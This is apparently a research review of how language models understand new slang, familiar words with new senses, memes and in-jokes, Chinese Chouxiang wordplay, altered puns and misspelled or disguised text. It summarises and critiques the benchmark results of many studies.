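Huang and colleagues found a much larger difference between words the model already knew and words it didn't. With RESS, GPT-4o scored 3.75 for accuracy on known words and 2.71 on unknown ones. They conclude that models rely too heavily on earlier exposure and are weak at inferring meanings. That may be true, but it is hard to tell because they counted a word as unknown if the model couldn't define it without help, however old the word was. The unknown group therefore contains the words that are hardest to guess, and these could well remain harder after the model has read the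 posts.

The choice of posts also matters, and it's hard to choose informative ones before you know what the word means. The post "What is the gutlessness fee?", for example, contains the expression but reveals nothing about its meaning. With ten random posts per word instead of all of them, GPT-4o mini's accuracy under RESS fell from 2.72 to 2.64. It was only 2.21 when the researchers picked the ten using rules that dictionary makers use to find good example sentences.

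### The newest models and web search

No published test yet seems to measure how well GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 define words coined after their cut-offs, or how much web search improves any model's definitions of such words. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (2026) combines language models with search to judge whether new Chinese expressions are toxic, but a model can sometimes do this without being able to define them.

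The gains from example sentences are the closest available evidence on whether search would help. Search could help more than the posts did, because it can return a page that states the meaning outright, which is what Huang and colleagues deleted. I expect it to help least in a word's first few days, before anyone has written an explanation. It may also help less when most results use an older meaning, as when a search for "crash out" returns pages about sleep or about teams losing early in a tournament.

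### Familiar words with new senses

Early research on slang in language models focused on detecting it. *Toward Informal Language Processing* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2024) built a dataset from film subtitles and tested whether models could detect slang and identify the region and period it came from. GPT-4 did well without any training on the task, but much smaller models in the style of BERT, a 2018 language model, did about as well after training on the dataset.

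A program can often detect slang by its vocabulary, but not when the same word has both slang and ordinary uses. *The SlangTrack Dataset* (Aloraini, Nenadic and colleagues, 2026) collects 12,712 passages containing one of ten such words, including "salty", "brownie" and "rodent". The passages come from a historical collection covering 1980 to 2010 and from tweets of the following decade. The slang use of "salty" was uncommon in the older texts but made up more than 70% of its uses on Twitter, so a model trained mostly on older text would learn to assume the ordinary meaning, which is usually wrong on Twitter.

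GPT-4o, without task-specific training, found 82% of the slang uses, but only 54% of the passages it labelled as slang were correct. The best system trained for the task, a version of BERT with added information about sentiment and emotion, found fewer of the slang uses (65%), but its slang labels were correct more often (81%).

The prompt may have caused some of GPT-4o's false alarms, since a question about slang suggests that there is some to find. BERT also had the advantage of training examples, from which it could learn that only about a fifth of the uses were slang. GPT-4o did not have this information.

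BERT's results depended heavily on the word. On a measure that combines how many slang uses it found with how often it was right, plain BERT scored 0.91 out of 1 for "salty" and 0.42 for "BMW". The collection has 731 slang uses of "salty" and only 15 of "BMW". Even a perfect score would show limited comprehension, because the label "slang" covers several meanings. "Salty" can mean resentful, tough, worn or vulgar, and a model can get full marks without identifying which one is meant.

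*Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (Denitto and Savoldi, 2026) used a more demanding test, in which models had to define slang terms. The 77 terms came from queer communities, and many also have everyday meanings, such as "bear", "tea" and "drag". They appeared in 1,024 sentences from Urban Dictionary, a website where users define slang. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3 32B, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.3 70B defined each term under four conditions: with or without the example sentence, and with a general prompt or one that called the term queer slang and the model an expert in it.

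For two of the models, the researchers checked 50 definitions by hand in each of the two most different conditions:

| Model | Term alone, general prompt | Term in a sentence, slang prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% correct, 4% partly correct | 100% correct |
| Llama 4 Scout | 64% correct, 8% partly correct | 90% correct, 10% partly correct |

The low scores for terms alone reflect both unclear prompts and real gaps in what the models could recall. Claude explained "ace" as great success or skill, and the researchers marked this wrong because they wanted the meaning related to asexuality. But the prompt hadn't said that "ace" was slang, and Claude's answer is a good definition of the word. Llama 4 Scout, by contrast, showed a real gap when it made up a meaning for "afab", which stands for "assigned female at birth". Both models also failed to define "lesbotorium" alone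 but worked it out from a sentence.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the sentence and how much from the slang prompt, because the hand-checked conditions changed both at once. The automatic scores cover all four conditions, but they are too insensitive to separate the two effects. One of them, BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how close two texts are in meaning, rose only from 0.85 to 0.86 for Claude, while the share of correct definitions in the hand-checked sample rose from 70% to 100%.

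Denitto and Savoldi also report that the models fall below a "human" score of 0.91, but no humans took the test. The score comes from comparing the reference definitions with GPT-5.5's rewrites of them, which naturally stay close to the originals.

### Guessing a missing slang word

Some tests remove the slang and ask the model to put it back. *Far Out* (Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi, 2026) did this with 377 phrases from Indian and Australian English, such as the Indian "prepone" (to move an event to an earlier time) and the Australian "smoko" (a work break). Each phrase had an example from Urban Dictionary, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote further scenes, 1,492 in total. The seven models tested were small, with at most about 8 billion parameters.

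When the models had to produce the missing phrase, their average accuracy was 0.02 without a hint and 0.04 when the prompt said that the answer was Indian or Australian slang. It was 0.49 when they could choose from four options. The average without a hint covers all seven models, but the other two cover only four.

Even an accuracy of 0.03 is weak evidence that the model doesn't understand the slang, because the test requires it to guess the exact word. The model never sees the slang, only a sentence with a gap that many words may fit. In one prompt, the missing word is something a person would rather ride on than take the stairs. "Lift", "elevator" and "escalator" all make sense, but only one of them can match the expected string.

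Several errors were near misses. In one scene, the best model at this task, OLMo 2 7B, wrote "pie" where the expected answer was "maggot bag", an Australian term for a meat pie. In another, it wrote "behemoth" for "absolute unit", a very large person. An Australian who has known "maggot bag" since childhood might well write "pie" too, but the study has no human scores to show how often that would happen. The same model also made worse errors, such as writing "34" for "amber fluid", which means beer.

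The multiple-choice version is fairer because the options include the correct slang term, but a model can rule out some of the others by grammar alone. The wrong options are random slang phrases from the same country, so some don't fit the sentence. For "I just got bitten by a ...", the options were "mossie" (a mosquito), "gonski", "ripping" and "munted". A model could reject "ripping" and "munted" without knowing any Australian slang.

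Scores also varied widely around the average of 0.49. On the scenes Gemini wrote, Qwen3 4B chose correctly 80% of the time for Indian slang and 59% for Australian, while Granite 4.0 1B scored 47% and 36%. Guessing would score 25%. The average score was higher for Indian slang (0.54) than for Australian (0.44), but only 64 of the 377 phrases were Indian, so a few easy ones could explain part of the difference.

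Models do much better when the test supplies the meaning or shows the word. Wu and Sun (2025), in *How do Language Models Generate Slang*, gave models a sentence with a gap, the definition of the missing slang and four words to choose from. On entries from the Online Slang Dictionary, GPT-4o chose the right word 95.9% of the time and Llama 3 8B 89.1%. When given the slang in a sentence and asked to choose its definition, GPT-4o scored 98.9% and Llama 3 8B 91.0%. On slang from the film subtitles, their scores on this second task were 91.3% and 84.4%.

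These results show that a small model can score around 90% on slang when the test doesn't depend on reproducing one exact phrase. They don't show that the models in *Far Out* understood Australian slang, because the two studies used different words and the Online Slang Dictionary is public, so its entries may have been in the training text.

### Slang that models invent

Wu and Sun mainly studied how slang from models differs from slang that people use. They had GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B produce 58,197 slang usages, each with a word, a definition and an example, and compared them with 9,115 dictionary entries. The dictionary entries were split fairly evenly between new words and old words with new senses. When either kind was allowed, the models coined new words much more often than they gave old words new senses.

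The words GPT-4o coined freely were also more elaborate, with an average of 2.6 meaningful parts, compared with 2.0 for coined words in the dictionary. Human slang was often about sex, money and other people, with plenty of swearing, while GPT-4o's definitions were more often about energy, laughter and surprise. Wu and Sun suspect that training models to avoid offensive output explains this difference, though they didn't test it. The dictionary may also exaggerate the difference, because its contributors chose which words to record.

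Models seem to know the usual ways of making words. Kim and colleagues gave models the building blocks of real Korean coinages that the models had been unable to define, and GPT-5.6 Sol produced the exact word 63.1% of the time. But models can still have different habits from people when they invent words on their own. When four copies of a model talked to each other in a simulated online community, abbreviations made up a larger share of the words that emerged than of the words people had coined.

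This matters for tests because researchers often ask a model to write their examples. The scenes that Gemini wrote for Dilsiz and colleagues average more than 400 characters, while the Indian examples from Urban Dictionary average 114. In one scene, an employee at a London advertising agency offers a colleague a "quick smoko", although the definition describes breaks on Australian building sites. Such text gives the model more context than a short post, but it is less like the messages in which people encounter slang. It also isn't clear that model-written text is good training material. Llama 3 8B chose the right definition for 91.0% of dictionary entries before extra training and about 91.4% afterwards, whether the training examples came from people or GPT-4o.

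### When the tone depends on the speaker

A reader can know what an expression means and still miss that the speaker is being unkind. In Chinese, "big smarty" looks like praise, but according to *New Terms, New Toxicity*, a film popularized it as a way to mock people who think they are geniuses. In the queer-slang study, Llama 4 Scout made a milder error of this kind when it explained "bi panic" as anxiety about a threat to one's bisexuality. People normally use the term light-heartedly for being flustered by attraction.

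Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, studied this problem in the language of people born from 2010 onwards. They give two gaming conversations that contain "let him cook". In the first, players admire a streamer's building skills, somebody says "let him cook", and another player predicts that he will win the tournament. In the second, a player scoffs that somebody thinks he can beat them one on one, and the reply is "let him cook" with a laugh, followed by a row of skull emojis. Only the context shows that the second use is mocking. Without the laugh and the emojis, a reader would need to know how the players felt about each other.

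The researchers collected 100 expressions and tested 24 people aged 11 to 14, 18 parents, 12 professional moderators and four AI systems. They scored each group on the basic meaning, on how the meaning varies with context, and on recognising possible harm:

| Score | Ages 11 to 14 | Parents | Moderators | GPT-4 | Claude | Gemini | Llama 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic meaning | 98% | 68% | 72% | 64.2% | 68.1% | 62.4% | 58.3% |
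| Context | 96% | 42% | 45% | 52.3% | 56.2% | 48.7% | 42.1% |
| Possible harm | 92% | 35% | 38% | 38.4% | 42.3% | 36.2% | 32.5% |

The models did about as well as the adults, and both did far worse than the young people, especially at recognising harm. Claude, the best model, identified 75.8% of direct risks, such as open bullying, but only 48.9% of risks hidden behind slang or humour.

The size of the gap is less certain. The groups took somewhat different tests. The young people explained expressions with the help of platform screenshots, the parents filled in an online questionnaire, and the moderators judged standardised cases. The marking also used interpretations that young people had approved, so their scores of near 100% are unsurprising. With only 12 moderators and 18 parents, a few unusually well-informed adults could have noticeably changed the adult averages.

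The evidence for the models' ranking is even weaker. Claude led GPT-4 by only four points on basic meaning, but a score of 68% on 100 expressions would have a margin of error of about nine points if each expression were marked simply right or wrong. The paper also doesn't specify which versions it tested. By 2025, "Claude" and "Gemini" each covered several models of very different ability, so nobody can repeat the test exactly or tell how much later models have improved.

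Mehta and Giunchiglia report that GPT-4 scores 52.3% for context overall, but their breakdown of context understanding gives it 67.3% for gaming, 65.8% for social media and 59.4% for mixed settings. An average can't be lower than all of its parts, so the two sets of figures must measure different things. The paper doesn't explain how they differ.

The prompts in the paper contain no conversations, which is the biggest problem with using it to judge whether models understand tone. They give the model an expression and ask what it means, how its meaning might vary between platforms, and what harm it might cause. A model could answer all three questions well for "let him cook" and still take a mocking reply as a compliment, or answer them badly and still recognise the mockery from the skull emojis. A more direct test would show models and people the same two conversations and ask whether the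 speaker in each was being kind.

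## Memes, in-jokes and playful writing that relies on shared culture

A dictionary can at least list both uses of "let him cook", but memes and in-jokes often have no entry to look up, because the writer has taken something the group already knows and changed it for the occasion. Suppose a colleague sends this message:

"Finance went full Gandalf over one missing receipt, but maybe the real refund was the friends we made along the way."

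Apart from the name, every word is ordinary, but knowing the words isn't enough. The reader also has to do three things:

1. Recognise the references. Gandalf is a wizard in *The Lord of the Rings*, and the scene that matters here is the one where he blocks a monster on a bridge and shouts "You shall not pass!" The second half borrows a stock joke about adventure stories, in which nobody finds any gold and someone remarks that the real treasure was the friends they made along the way.
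2. See what the writer changed. The finance department now plays the wizard, an expenses claim plays the monster, and "treasure" has become "refund".
3. Infer why. The wizard makes an office refusal look absurdly grand. The treasure joke belongs to people who came home with nothing, so the writer didn't get the money and is making light of it.

The message means that finance rejected the claim because a receipt was missing. The writer is annoyed but joking, and never states that the claim failed. A model that recognized the reference to Gandalf but missed the treasure joke might wrongly report that the writer had made friends in the finance department.

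### Recognising the reference

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *MemeBench*, scored similar steps separately. They collected 1,253 Chinese and English image memes, half of them about anime, comics and games, and asked models to explain each one. Their checklists covered what the image shows, who or what it refers to, the background a reader needs, and how the joke works. One meme shows Zhuge Liang, an ancient Chinese official, holding an Oscar as he mourns Zhou Yu, which implies that his grief is an act. A model described the picture correctly but took it for a scene of political scheming.

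All 26 models described the memes' visible content more reliably than they supplied the background. The gap was 22.6 points for the strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini explained 60.3% of the memes completely, compared with 40.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 38.3% for Claude Opus 5.

These totals probably understate the models' ability. A complete explanation had to meet about 12 checklist items on average, so a model that met 96% of them, with random misses, would score only about 61%. The checklists also required exact names, so a model could understand the joke but fail because it didn't name the character. The gap between recognizing what a meme shows and knowing the background it relies on is better evidence. Nearly every meme had at least three items about visible content, so the visible-content checklists weren't easier merely because they were shorter.

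A model can also explain what a meme means without correctly explaining where it came from. In *Are Large Language Models Chronically Online Surfers?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked models to explain Chinese phrases such as "treetree", which means crunchy and comes from a streamer's pronunciation of the Chinese word. Human raters fully accepted 73.6% of DeepSeek-V3's explanations of meaning and 35.4% of its explanations of origin, compared with 53.9% and 18.5% for GPT-4o. However, the two scores cover different phrases. Most memes with a known origin were quotations, which were also among the hardest to explain, so the gap between the scores partly reflects harder material.

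A model that doesn't know where a phrase comes from can generally still understand it in its usual form, since it can learn "treetree" like any other word. The origin matters more when somebody alters the phrase, as in the refund joke, because the reader needs to know the original to see the change.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AVMeme Exam*, compared surface content with culture more directly. They wrote multiple-choice questions about 1,032 well-known internet sounds and videos. Some questions ask only about the words spoken in the clip. Others ask what is going on, why the clip became funny or popular, when people use it, or where it comes from. The scores below are for models that received both sound and video, after the researchers removed questions that three models had all guessed without the clip:

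| Model | Spoken words | Context | Humour and popularity | Usage | World knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Omni | 82.4% | 58.7% | 49.4% | 56.5% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.6% | 66.1% | 60.0% | 57.1% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.3% | 80.4% | 75.3% | 71.0% | 83.1% |

The columns may differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to culture, so comparing models is more informative than comparing columns. Qwen3-Omni was 8 points behind Gemini 3 Pro on spoken words but 38 points behind on world knowledge, so a test of spoken words alone would have made the two models look similar.

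Gemini 3 Pro did worse on usage questions than on world knowledge questions, so a model that recognises a clip may still get its use wrong. One usage question is about how a college student might use "You shall not pass" as a joke. The best option is to describe a hard final exam, so the model has to recognise the pun on "pass".

When Gemini 3 Pro reasoned at length instead of briefly, its scores on context and humour stayed the same and its usage score fell by a negligible 1.2 points. Its world knowledge score with sound alone rose from 68.8% to 77.9%, apparently because it had more time to identify the clip. Telling smaller models the name of the meme raised their scores by roughly 10 points, though some of that gain must come from names that reveal the answer, such as a song title.

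Jiang and colleagues also tested 20 frequent internet users on clips from their own culture. On clips they already knew, participants did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 3 Pro scored 16 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash overall, so the best model had probably overtaken the average participant on these questions by late 2025.

### Chouxiang: sounds, pictures and split characters

Chouxiang ("abstract") is a playful style of Chinese internet writing in which the reader has to decode a sentence before looking for the joke. It began around 2015, partly as a way to get insults past censors, and is now common in ordinary joking. Writers replace words with similar-sounding words, emojis, or pieces of characters. For example, they may split the character for "OK" and type its two halves side by side.

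Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Capability Boundaries of LLMs in Mastering of Chinese Chouxiang Language*, built a test called Mouse from 1,099 such sentences. One of them, read sign by sign, comes out as "small, flame emoji, juice, you, circled 8, want life, chilli emoji". Four of the signs stand for sounds:

| What the writer typed | How it sounds | What it stands for |
| --- | --- | --- |
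| Flame emoji | huǒ (fire) | huǒ, the middle of xiǎohuǒzi (young man) |
| Character for juice | zhī | zi, the end of the same word |
| Circled 8 | bā (eight) | bù (not) |
| Chilli emoji | là (spicy) | le, a particle that ends the sentence |

The decoded sentence is "xiǎohuǒzi, nǐ bù yào mìng le", literally "young man, you don't want your life any more". The reader still has to recognise this as a way of calling someone reckless. The paper's translation is "Young man, are you out of your mind?" A failed translation in the paper turns the emoji into "little flame", keeps the 8 and leaves "spicy" at the end.

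Mouse has six tasks. A model translates the sentence into standard Chinese, identifies which kinds of substitution it contains, names the writer's intention, judges whether it is toxic, chooses its meaning from three options, and picks the Chouxiang sentence that fits a gap in a conversation. The last two tasks use 100 items each. The four strongest models, all from around the end of 2025, scored as follows on three of the tasks:

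| Model | Translation | Choosing the meaning | Filling the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.494 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 0.448 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.441 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.404 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

GPT-5.2's translations earned full marks for 39.7% of the sentences, half marks for about 9% and no marks for about 50%.

The scores for choosing the meaning are much higher, but they are weaker evidence of understanding because the model only has to check whether an option such as "Young man, are you out of your mind?" fits the sounds. Guessing would score 0.33. The 100 items are also a hand-picked subset, so the two columns don't cover the same sentences. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best translation score but the worst of the four for choosing the meaning, which is a reason not to treat either score as a general measure of understanding.

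The test may also have disadvantaged models that reason at length. Lin and colleagues limited output to 128 tokens and told models to give only the answer. Working out that a chilli stands for "là" and "là" for "le" takes several steps, and 128 tokens leave little room for them. The paper doesn't specify whether the limit applied to the commercial models or whether hidden reasoning counted towards it, and it includes no run with a higher limit. The limit probably didn't often cut off Doubao-Seed-1.8's answers, since that model scored 0.94 on choosing the meaning. The translation scores are best read as showing how the models performed without much reasoning.

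The researchers suspect that Qwen3-32B has the opposite problem and reasons too much. They report that it did worse than the smaller Qwen3-14B on most tasks, but in their main results it did worse on three of the six tasks and better on the other three. In one example, Qwen3-32B got a sentence asking a streamer to hurry up and start broadcasting badly wrong, producing the opening line of a Chinese tongue-twister about eight hundred soldiers. That output doesn't show whether the model had reasoned too much or too little.

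The automatic scoring of translations looks sound. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the judge, and its agreement with people on 150 items was generally between 0.8 and 0.9, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But DeepSeek-V3.2 was also the top translator, by less than 0.05. A slight bias toward its own wording could produce that lead without lowering the agreement much, so its first place is less certain than the general level of the scores.

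Human participants took only the gap-filling task. The three who knew Chouxiang culture scored 95%, and the two who didn't scored 64%. Five people are too few for precise estimates, but the difference is large and in the expected direction. GPT-5.2 scored below both groups, and Doubao-Seed-1.8 scored between them. There is no human score for translation, so it is unknown how far a score of 0.494 falls below an experienced reader's.

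Models did worst at identifying the writer's techniques and intentions. GPT-5.2 scored highest at detecting whether a sentence contained each kind of substitution, with 0.562, where guessing would give 0.5. It could therefore decode many sentences whose tricks it couldn't classify. The best score for naming the writer's intention from eight categories was 0.317, where guessing would give 0.125. These categories overlap, though, since a sentence can be both a complaint and a joke. The "young man" sentence is labeled a comment in the paper's list of labels, but the answer given in its diagram of the tasks is "making a joke".

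### Nonsense with a point

Some playful writing is easy to parse but looks like nonsense until the reader sees the point. *Drivel-ology* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) calls this "nonsense with depth". In one of its examples, a speaker admires Che Guevara's anti-capitalism so much that he has bought all the merchandise. A reader who doesn't know what Guevara stood for will miss the mockery of people who express their politics by buying things.

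The dataset contains 600 such texts and 600 others in six languages, with Mandarin the most common. Seven models, all either small or now old, attempted four tasks: telling the two groups apart, labelling the technique, explaining the hidden point, and choosing the right explanation from five. DeepSeek-V3 did best overall, separating the two groups with 81.67% accuracy and averaging 3.59 out of 5 from an AI judge for its written explanations. GPT-4o mini scored 75.00% and 2.90, Claude 3.5 Haiku 71.90% and 3.39, and Llama 3 8B 57.81% and 2.63.

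As with Chouxiang, the models did much better when they could choose an explanation. Scores on the standard version ranged from 77.39% to 86.83%, compared with 20% for guessing. Scores fell sharply on a "hard" version that offered four explanations and "none of the above", to 15.50% for DeepSeek-V3 and 1.67% for Llama 3 8B.

The most likely reason for this collapse is that "none of the above" was usually correct and the models picked the closest explanation instead. All three versions of the prompt encourage this by asking for the option that "best" represents the text. The researchers attribute the collapse to a weakness in subtle reasoning, but a score of 1.67% is far worse than guessing, and a model that found the right explanation 77% of the time in the standard version should have found it here too if it had still been on the list. The hard version therefore seems to measure how readily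 a model rejects every option. Qwen3 14B scored 45.83% on it and Qwen3 4B only 6.00%, although the two were within 3 points of each other on the standard version.

Some of the labels are also open to dispute. In one text, the speaker says he hates two kinds of people, starts to describe those who don't finish their sentences, and stops. Annotators could call this a paradox, because he does what he condemns, or misdirection, because he never finishes the list. Wang and colleagues acknowledge such disagreements, and a reviewer removed texts whose meaning was too contested. Removing them makes the answers more reliable but also excludes many of the cases in which readers from the same culture would disagree.

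The line between deep and empty nonsense is also unclear. One of the prompts gives "boys will be boys" as an example of a meaningless statement, though people use it to excuse bad behaviour. Much of the supposedly pure nonsense came from Ruozhiba, a Chinese forum that Xie and colleagues note other researchers have used as a source of jokes. A model that found meaning in one of those posts may have been right, and the study has no human scores for comparison.

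### Changing a joke so that it no longer works

A model that explains a famous joke may only be repeating an explanation from its training text. Researchers can test for this by changing the joke so that it is no longer funny. *One Joke to Rule them All?* (2025) gives a simple example of such an edit.

The original joke, about a grizzly that kept talking, ends with "He was unbearable", and the edited version ends with "He was intolerable". The meaning is almost the same, but the edit removes the pun on "bear".

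Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025), in *Pun Unintended*, systematically altered 200 puns. One of them was "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", which plays on "drag on". In four separate versions, they replaced "dragon" with a similar creature ("wyvern"), a synonym for the hidden meaning ("prolong"), a nonsense phrase that sounds similar ("brag gone") and an unrelated word ("tick"). They then asked seven models whether each sentence contained a pun.

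GPT-4o, the best model overall, correctly rejected 59% of the altered puns that used a synonym for the hidden meaning, but only 33% of those that used a similar-sounding phrase. All the models rejected more than 80% of randomly generated sentences, so they weren't calling everything a pun. They seem to have responded to sentences that were structured like jokes, or to have remembered the original puns.

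A second test supports the first of these explanations. Many English puns follow a formula, such as "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest". In an established collection, 171 of the 173 test sentences that used one of six common formulas were puns, so a model could do well by spotting the formula. When Zangari and Marcuzzo balanced the formulas with an equal number of ordinary sentences, the share of GPT-4o's "pun" verdicts that were correct fell from about 98% to 80%.

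The 33% figure warrants some caution, because a person might also hear "drag on" in "brag gone" and call it a bad pun. The researchers suggest that models internally repair the broken joke. This is useful when a message contains a typo, and it isn't clear from the question that models shouldn't do it here. The version with "prolong" has nothing to repair, so GPT-4o's errors on it are harder to excuse. The study has no human accuracy scores, but *Words at Play* (2026), a test of spoken puns, found that people tend to answer "not a pun", the opposite of the models' bias.

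Five native English speakers examined 80 of GPT-4o's wrong answers. In 66, the context didn't support the meanings the model proposed, and in 50, the model had paired words that don't look or sound enough alike to make a pun. The poor pairings may be partly because a model that receives tokens has no direct access to sound.

Models may also be able to recognise jokes they have not memorised. On 128 puns that the researchers gathered or wrote themselves, mixed with as many ordinary sentences, GPT-4o had a combined score of 86.9% for finding puns and avoiding false alarms. Calling every sentence a pun would score about 67%. RoBERTa, trained on the established collection, scored 92.5% on that collection but 64.0% on the new material, so little of what it had learned carried over. *Jokes Aside* (2026) argues that a model able to write tailored versions of a joke has probably learned some of the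 mechanisms of humour, and GPT-4o's score on the new puns fits that view.

Training may partly correct the tendency to see puns where there are none. *I See What You Did There* (2026) found the same bias in models interpreting puns that combine images and text, and found that prompts presuming a pun was or wasn't there swayed the models. Further training that included examples without puns made them better at rejecting such examples.

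Puns depend mostly on language, so these results don't transfer directly to memes, but the method would. A tester could change "the real refund was the friends we made along the way" to "the real refund was the form we filled in on Tuesday" and see whether a model still explained it as the "real treasure" meme.

### Does it matter how many references a text contains?

No published test seems to vary the number of references in a text while keeping its message the same, so the effect of meme density is unmeasured. *MemeBench* comes closest, since 27.6% of its memes cite two or more source works. Even a separate score for these wouldn't isolate the effect of density, because those memes may also be more obscure or have longer checklists.

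Putting several references in one sentence could make it harder or easier to understand. If a sentence contains three references, all of them needed to understand it, and a model recognises each one 80% of the time, independently of the others, it will recognise all three only about half the time. But one reference can also help a reader work out another. Someone who has never heard of Gandalf can guess from the missing receipt and the lost refund that finance refused to pay.

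A suitable test would include four versions of the same message, with zero, one, two and three references, and questions about what happened rather than what the joke means. For the message about finance, the question could be whether the writer got the money back. People who know the references would also have to take the test.

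## Misspelled, scrambled and disguised characters

A model can recognize every word of a meme and still misunderstand it. With misspelled or disguised text, the model first has to work out what the words are, even if the message is as simple as "What is the problem?" People do this largely by shape and position, since "pr0blem" looks much like "problem", but a language model receives only tokens.

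### One word in seven spellings

Imagine a tokenizer that has tokens for the whole word "problem", for the pieces "prob", "por", "blem", "pr", "bl", "el" and "em", and for every single character. If it works from the left and always takes the longest piece that fits, it splits seven versions of the word like this:

| Spelling | What the writer did | Tokens | Count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| problem | Nothing | problem | 1 |
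| probkem | Hit the key next to "l" | prob, k, em | 3 |
| porblem | Swapped two letters | por, blem | 2 |
| pelborm | Scrambled the inner letters | p, el, b, o, r, m | 6 |
| pr0bl3m | Used leetspeak (digits for letters) | pr, 0, bl, 3, m | 5 |
| prоblem | Used a homoglyph, the Cyrillic "о" | pr, Cyrillic о, blem | 3 |
| problem | Added an invisible character after each letter | p, ?, r, ?, o, ?, b, ?, l, ?, e, ?, m, ? | 14 |

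Real tokenizers have far larger vocabularies and would split some of these differently. The last two versions look correct on a screen, but neither gives the model the token for "problem". People can read leetspeak because a zero looks like an "o". A model that receives only text can't see the resemblance and must learn the substitution from examples.

### Ordinary typing errors

People's typos depend on the keyboard layout, unlike typos that testers make by changing letters at random. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MulTypo, a program that imitates people's typos in 12 languages. It picks a word, favouring longer ones, and then a position in the word, favouring the middle and end. It then replaces the letter with a neighbour on that language's keyboard, adds a stray letter, drops one, or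 swaps two. It swaps only letters that a touch typist hits with different hands, because these swaps usually happen when one hand gets ahead of the other. It leaves numbers alone so that a typo can't change the answer to a sum.

To check that the typos looked real, the researchers showed people 15 sentences with MulTypo's errors and 15 with errors that were not based on the keyboard layout. On average, English readers judged 10 of the MulTypo sentences natural, compared with about 5 of the others. Readers also found the MulTypo sentences more natural in every other language except Arabic, where there was no clear difference.

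The team then tested 18 open models with up to 13 billion parameters. With one typo for every ten words, accuracy usually fell modestly. The table shows the relative drop in average score for the three model families in the eight languages with the most test material. A negative figure means the score rose.

| Language | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | OLMo 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | −2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
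| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| Greek | −0.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models cope best in languages that have plenty of training text and use the Latin alphabet. The results for French and German, where models coped better, and Hindi, where they coped worse, fit this conclusion. Other languages fit it less well. Qwen3 lost more performance in English than in Russian or Arabic, and Gemma 3 lost none in Greek. The tests also varied by language, so some of these differences may come from the tasks.

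Larger models weren't reliably more robust. Gemma's relative drop shrank from 9.9% for the smallest model to 3.7% for the largest, but Qwen's was 5.7% for both its smallest and its largest, with 8.2% in between. *LANTERN* (2026) found no clear link with size either. On one reasoning test, Phi-4 had the largest drop, 9.79%, while the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B improved slightly. That improvement probably means little, because the score of a model that is close to guessing can't fall much further. In the MulTypo tests, training models to follow instructions raised their scores on clean text but didn't make them more robust.

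The type of task mattered more. Typos barely affected Qwen's ability to judge whether one sentence follows from another, but they hurt its performance more on arithmetic word problems. The kind of typo also made a big difference in arithmetic. With seven typos for every ten words, Gemma 3 4B solved 38.8% of the problems when the typos came from MulTypo and 12.0% when they didn't reflect the keyboard layout. On the other four tests, the gap was less than 6 points.

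The researchers suggest that realistic typos are easier because similar ones appear in training data. But that should help on every test, and the gap between realistic and cruder typos was large only in arithmetic. If the cruder typos could also change digits, that would explain the pattern better, since a reader can correct "aples" but not a wrong digit.

MulTypo covers only physical keyboards, so it leaves out touchscreens and autocorrect, which produce different mistakes. It also leaves out Chinese, which people usually type by sound before choosing the characters from a list, so a slip can produce a correctly written character that is the wrong one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) examines the equivalent errors in Japanese, which most research on typos has not covered.

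### What a typo does inside a model

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports larger drops, including in a fairly recent commercial model. The researchers misspelled one word in every ten, either by replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key ("reaspn") or by swapping two letters ("porblem"). Their four tests covered reading, everyday physics, likely continuations of a text, and arithmetic word problems from the widely used GSM8K set.

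GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026, averaged 90.8% on clean text and 81.5% on text with neighbouring-key typos. With its reasoning mode on, it fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%. Romanou and colleagues, by contrast, had found that Claude Opus 4.5's drop shrank slightly when it reasoned step by step. Extra reasoning evidently doesn't always correct a misreading, and may even build on it.

Open models' scores fell most on GSM8K. Qwen3.5-9B dropped from 84.5% to 70.6% with neighbouring-key typos and to 56.9% with swapped letters. Adding filler such as "um" or "you know" hardly changed its score, so longer text didn't cause the drops.

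The direction of these drops is much better established than their size, for two reasons. First, Zhu and colleagues don't mention excluding numbers from the swaps, and they report that numbers dominated the failures on GSM8K. If a swap turned "48" into "84", the model was right to give a different answer. Second, the paper's figures are inconsistent. In the main results, swapping letters lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 69.8% to 42.0%. In a later experiment with the same model, test and typo rate, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.2%.

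The researchers trace the harm to two changes inside the model. A typo breaks a familiar token into unfamiliar pieces, and those pieces draw a large share of the model's attention. In Qwen3.5-9B, when three words in ten had swapped letters, the damaged tokens received 53% of all attention. They call this "attention diversion", which suggests that the pieces take attention away from the rest of the question.

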